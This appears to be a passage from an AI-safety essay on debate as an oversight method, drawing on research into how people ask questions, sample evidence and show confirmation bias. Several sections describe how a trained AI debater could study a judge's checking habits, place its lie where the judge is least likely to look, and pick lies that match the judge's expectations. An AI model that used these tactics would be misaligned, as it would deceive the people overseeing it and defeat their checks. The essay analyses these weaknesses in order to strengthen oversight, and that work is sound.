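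In practice, auditors don't always keep the two steps apart or explain their choices. The FRC found that audit teams rarely recorded why they had selected a key item. Those that did usually wrote only that they had taken everything above half the planning threshold, with little or no explanation of why they used half. Several teams had recorded their sampling method as "random" when they had picked items by hand. If developers made the same mistake in a debate, they would claim a guarantee they didn't have.

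UK standards still permit haphazard sampling, and the FRC accepts that it is sometimes the most suitable method, for example when auditors walk through a warehouse and compare the stock with the records. The FRC wants firms to encourage random sampling where it is feasible, and all the firms agreed to consider labelling it the preferred method.

### Asking the most informative question

A random draw doesn't use anything the judge knows. Psychologists who study how people ask questions usually compare them with an ideal questioner who uses all the available knowledge. They measure a question by its *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty on average. A yes-or-no question can provide at most one bit.

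*How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* gives the example of 15 animals, five of which can fly and one of which is the target. Asking whether the target can fly leaves either five or ten animals and yields about 0.92 bits of information. Asking whether it is one particular animal yields only about 0.35 bits, because the answer will probably be no, which leaves 14 animals. The most informative yes-or-no questions divide the possibilities as evenly as possible, and according to *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, Navarro and Perfors proved that this strategy also needs the fewest tests.

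The same paper describes an experiment by Ruggeri and Lombrozo in which participants aged 7 to 18 asked yes-or-no questions to find the cause of an event. Older participants asked questions that narrowed the search more effectively, and they needed fewer of them.

Structured support, or *scaffolding*, can also improve people's questions. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* studied about 130 children aged four to six, who had to find the right category among 14. The best strategy took three questions. Children who received scaffolding asked more informative questions than the others, but the difference was small. Scaffolding explained about 3 percent of the variation between children (p = 0.045), while age explained about 9 percent. Adult judges might benefit more from training, or they might benefit less because they already ask better questions.

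A good question is useful only if the person draws the right conclusion from the answer. The paper on fault diagnosis uses the example of a network of tanks and pipes with a source of contamination. If the water at some point is clean, every tank upstream of that point must be clean too. Someone who doesn't realise this may choose a good place to test and still suspect tanks that the test has ruled out.

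#### A good question for the wrong opponent

An informative question isn't necessarily the right one to ask in a debate. Calculating how informative a question is assumes the questioner knows how likely each possibility is, but Alice can work out what the judge expects and then choose where to put her lie.

Suppose exactly one of eight sub-claims is false, and the judge can check only one. The judge thinks a surprising statistic has a 40 percent chance of being the false one, and splits the remaining 60 percent equally among the other seven. Checking the statistic yields an expected 0.97 bits of information, and checking any of the others yields about 0.42. A judge who maximises expected information will therefore always check the statistic. If the judge's probabilities are right, this catches the lie in 40 percent of debates, but an Alice who anticipates it can avoid being caught by putting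 the lie in a different sub-claim.

Halving doesn't have this weakness, but it needs a question that covers many possibilities at once. Binary search between two servers provides such a question at every midpoint, but a judge facing eight sub-claims about history or medicine usually has no single question that would show that four of them are correct.

#### Spreading checks too evenly

People may also ignore that some things are more important to check than others. In the experiments in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, participants had a limited number of samples for learning about many alternatives. They often divided the samples equally among the alternatives they selected, which was usually far from the best allocation.

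Equal attention is ideal for an AND over sub-claims that Alice marks as true, provided the judge leaves none out. It works less well for an argument with one crucial part, such as the data in the earlier example of a trial and its reanalyses. The participants in this experiment were looking for good options rather than lies, so the result only suggests that judges might make the same mistake.

### Positive tests and expected results

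*Positive testing* means asking questions whose answer should be yes if one's own hypothesis is true. A no can therefore refute the hypothesis. In the case of the 99 papers, Li and colleagues' sampling rule consists of positive tests, because Bob draws only from the papers that Alice marked as favourable.

Positive tests miss errors outside the cases that the hypothesis covers, for example in papers that Alice left off her list. Similarly, a judge who suspects that Alice lies about industry-funded research, and so checks only industry-funded papers, may find some lies there but never learn that she also lies about other research.

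A person may also give supporting evidence too much weight after finding it. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* tested whether this depends on how the evidence is laid out. In one task, the 161 participants chose between two hypotheses, and their choice indicated whether they had relied on confirming evidence.

| Layout | Participants | Choice indicating reliance on confirming evidence |
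|---|---|---|
| Text | 55 | 67.3% |
| Hypotheses in columns | 55 | 61.8% |
| Hypotheses in rows | 51 | 39.2% |

The differences between layouts are statistically significant overall (p = 0.009). Participants weighed evidence that the researchers had already gathered, so the experiment doesn't show which questions they would have asked. It suggests that developers should set the layout of a debate instead of leaving it to the debaters.

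Expectations also affect whether people look for mistakes. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran a randomized experiment during recruitment for research jobs at a large international economic organization. Candidates did a coding task in which a simple mistake would produce either an expected or an unexpected result. They were 20 percent more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

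The candidates had a strong reason to do well, and they were checking their own work. A judge reading someone else's argument may be more suspicious. But if judges behave similarly, Alice can make a lie less likely to be caught by choosing one that fits what they already believe. Training that rewards her for winning would push her towards such lies, even if nobody told her about this bias.

### An opponent who studies the judge

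None of these studies involved a debate, and in most of them nobody tried to learn and exploit the participants' habits, so it is hard to predict how judges would perform against a trained Alice. A bias that does little harm in a neutral task could do a lot of harm if she exploits it.

An opponent might not need much practice to learn the judge's habits. If a judge switches halves 65 percent of the time, a standard statistical test needs about 85 observed choices to detect the habit four times out of five. Ten debates with ten levels each would supply 90. The judge's questions may reveal habits too. In *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, children and adults trying to identify a hidden monster reused and recombined concepts from their earlier questions. Reusing concepts can be an efficient way to think of a good question, but it gives an opponent who has read the earlier questions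 a clue about the next one.

Judges could also learn from their losses and change what they check, which experiments with neutral tasks don't measure. If Alice faces many judges and doesn't know which one she has, their different suspicions about economics or medicine might partly cancel out. Their tendency to avoid repeats probably wouldn't cancel out, because most people seem to share it.
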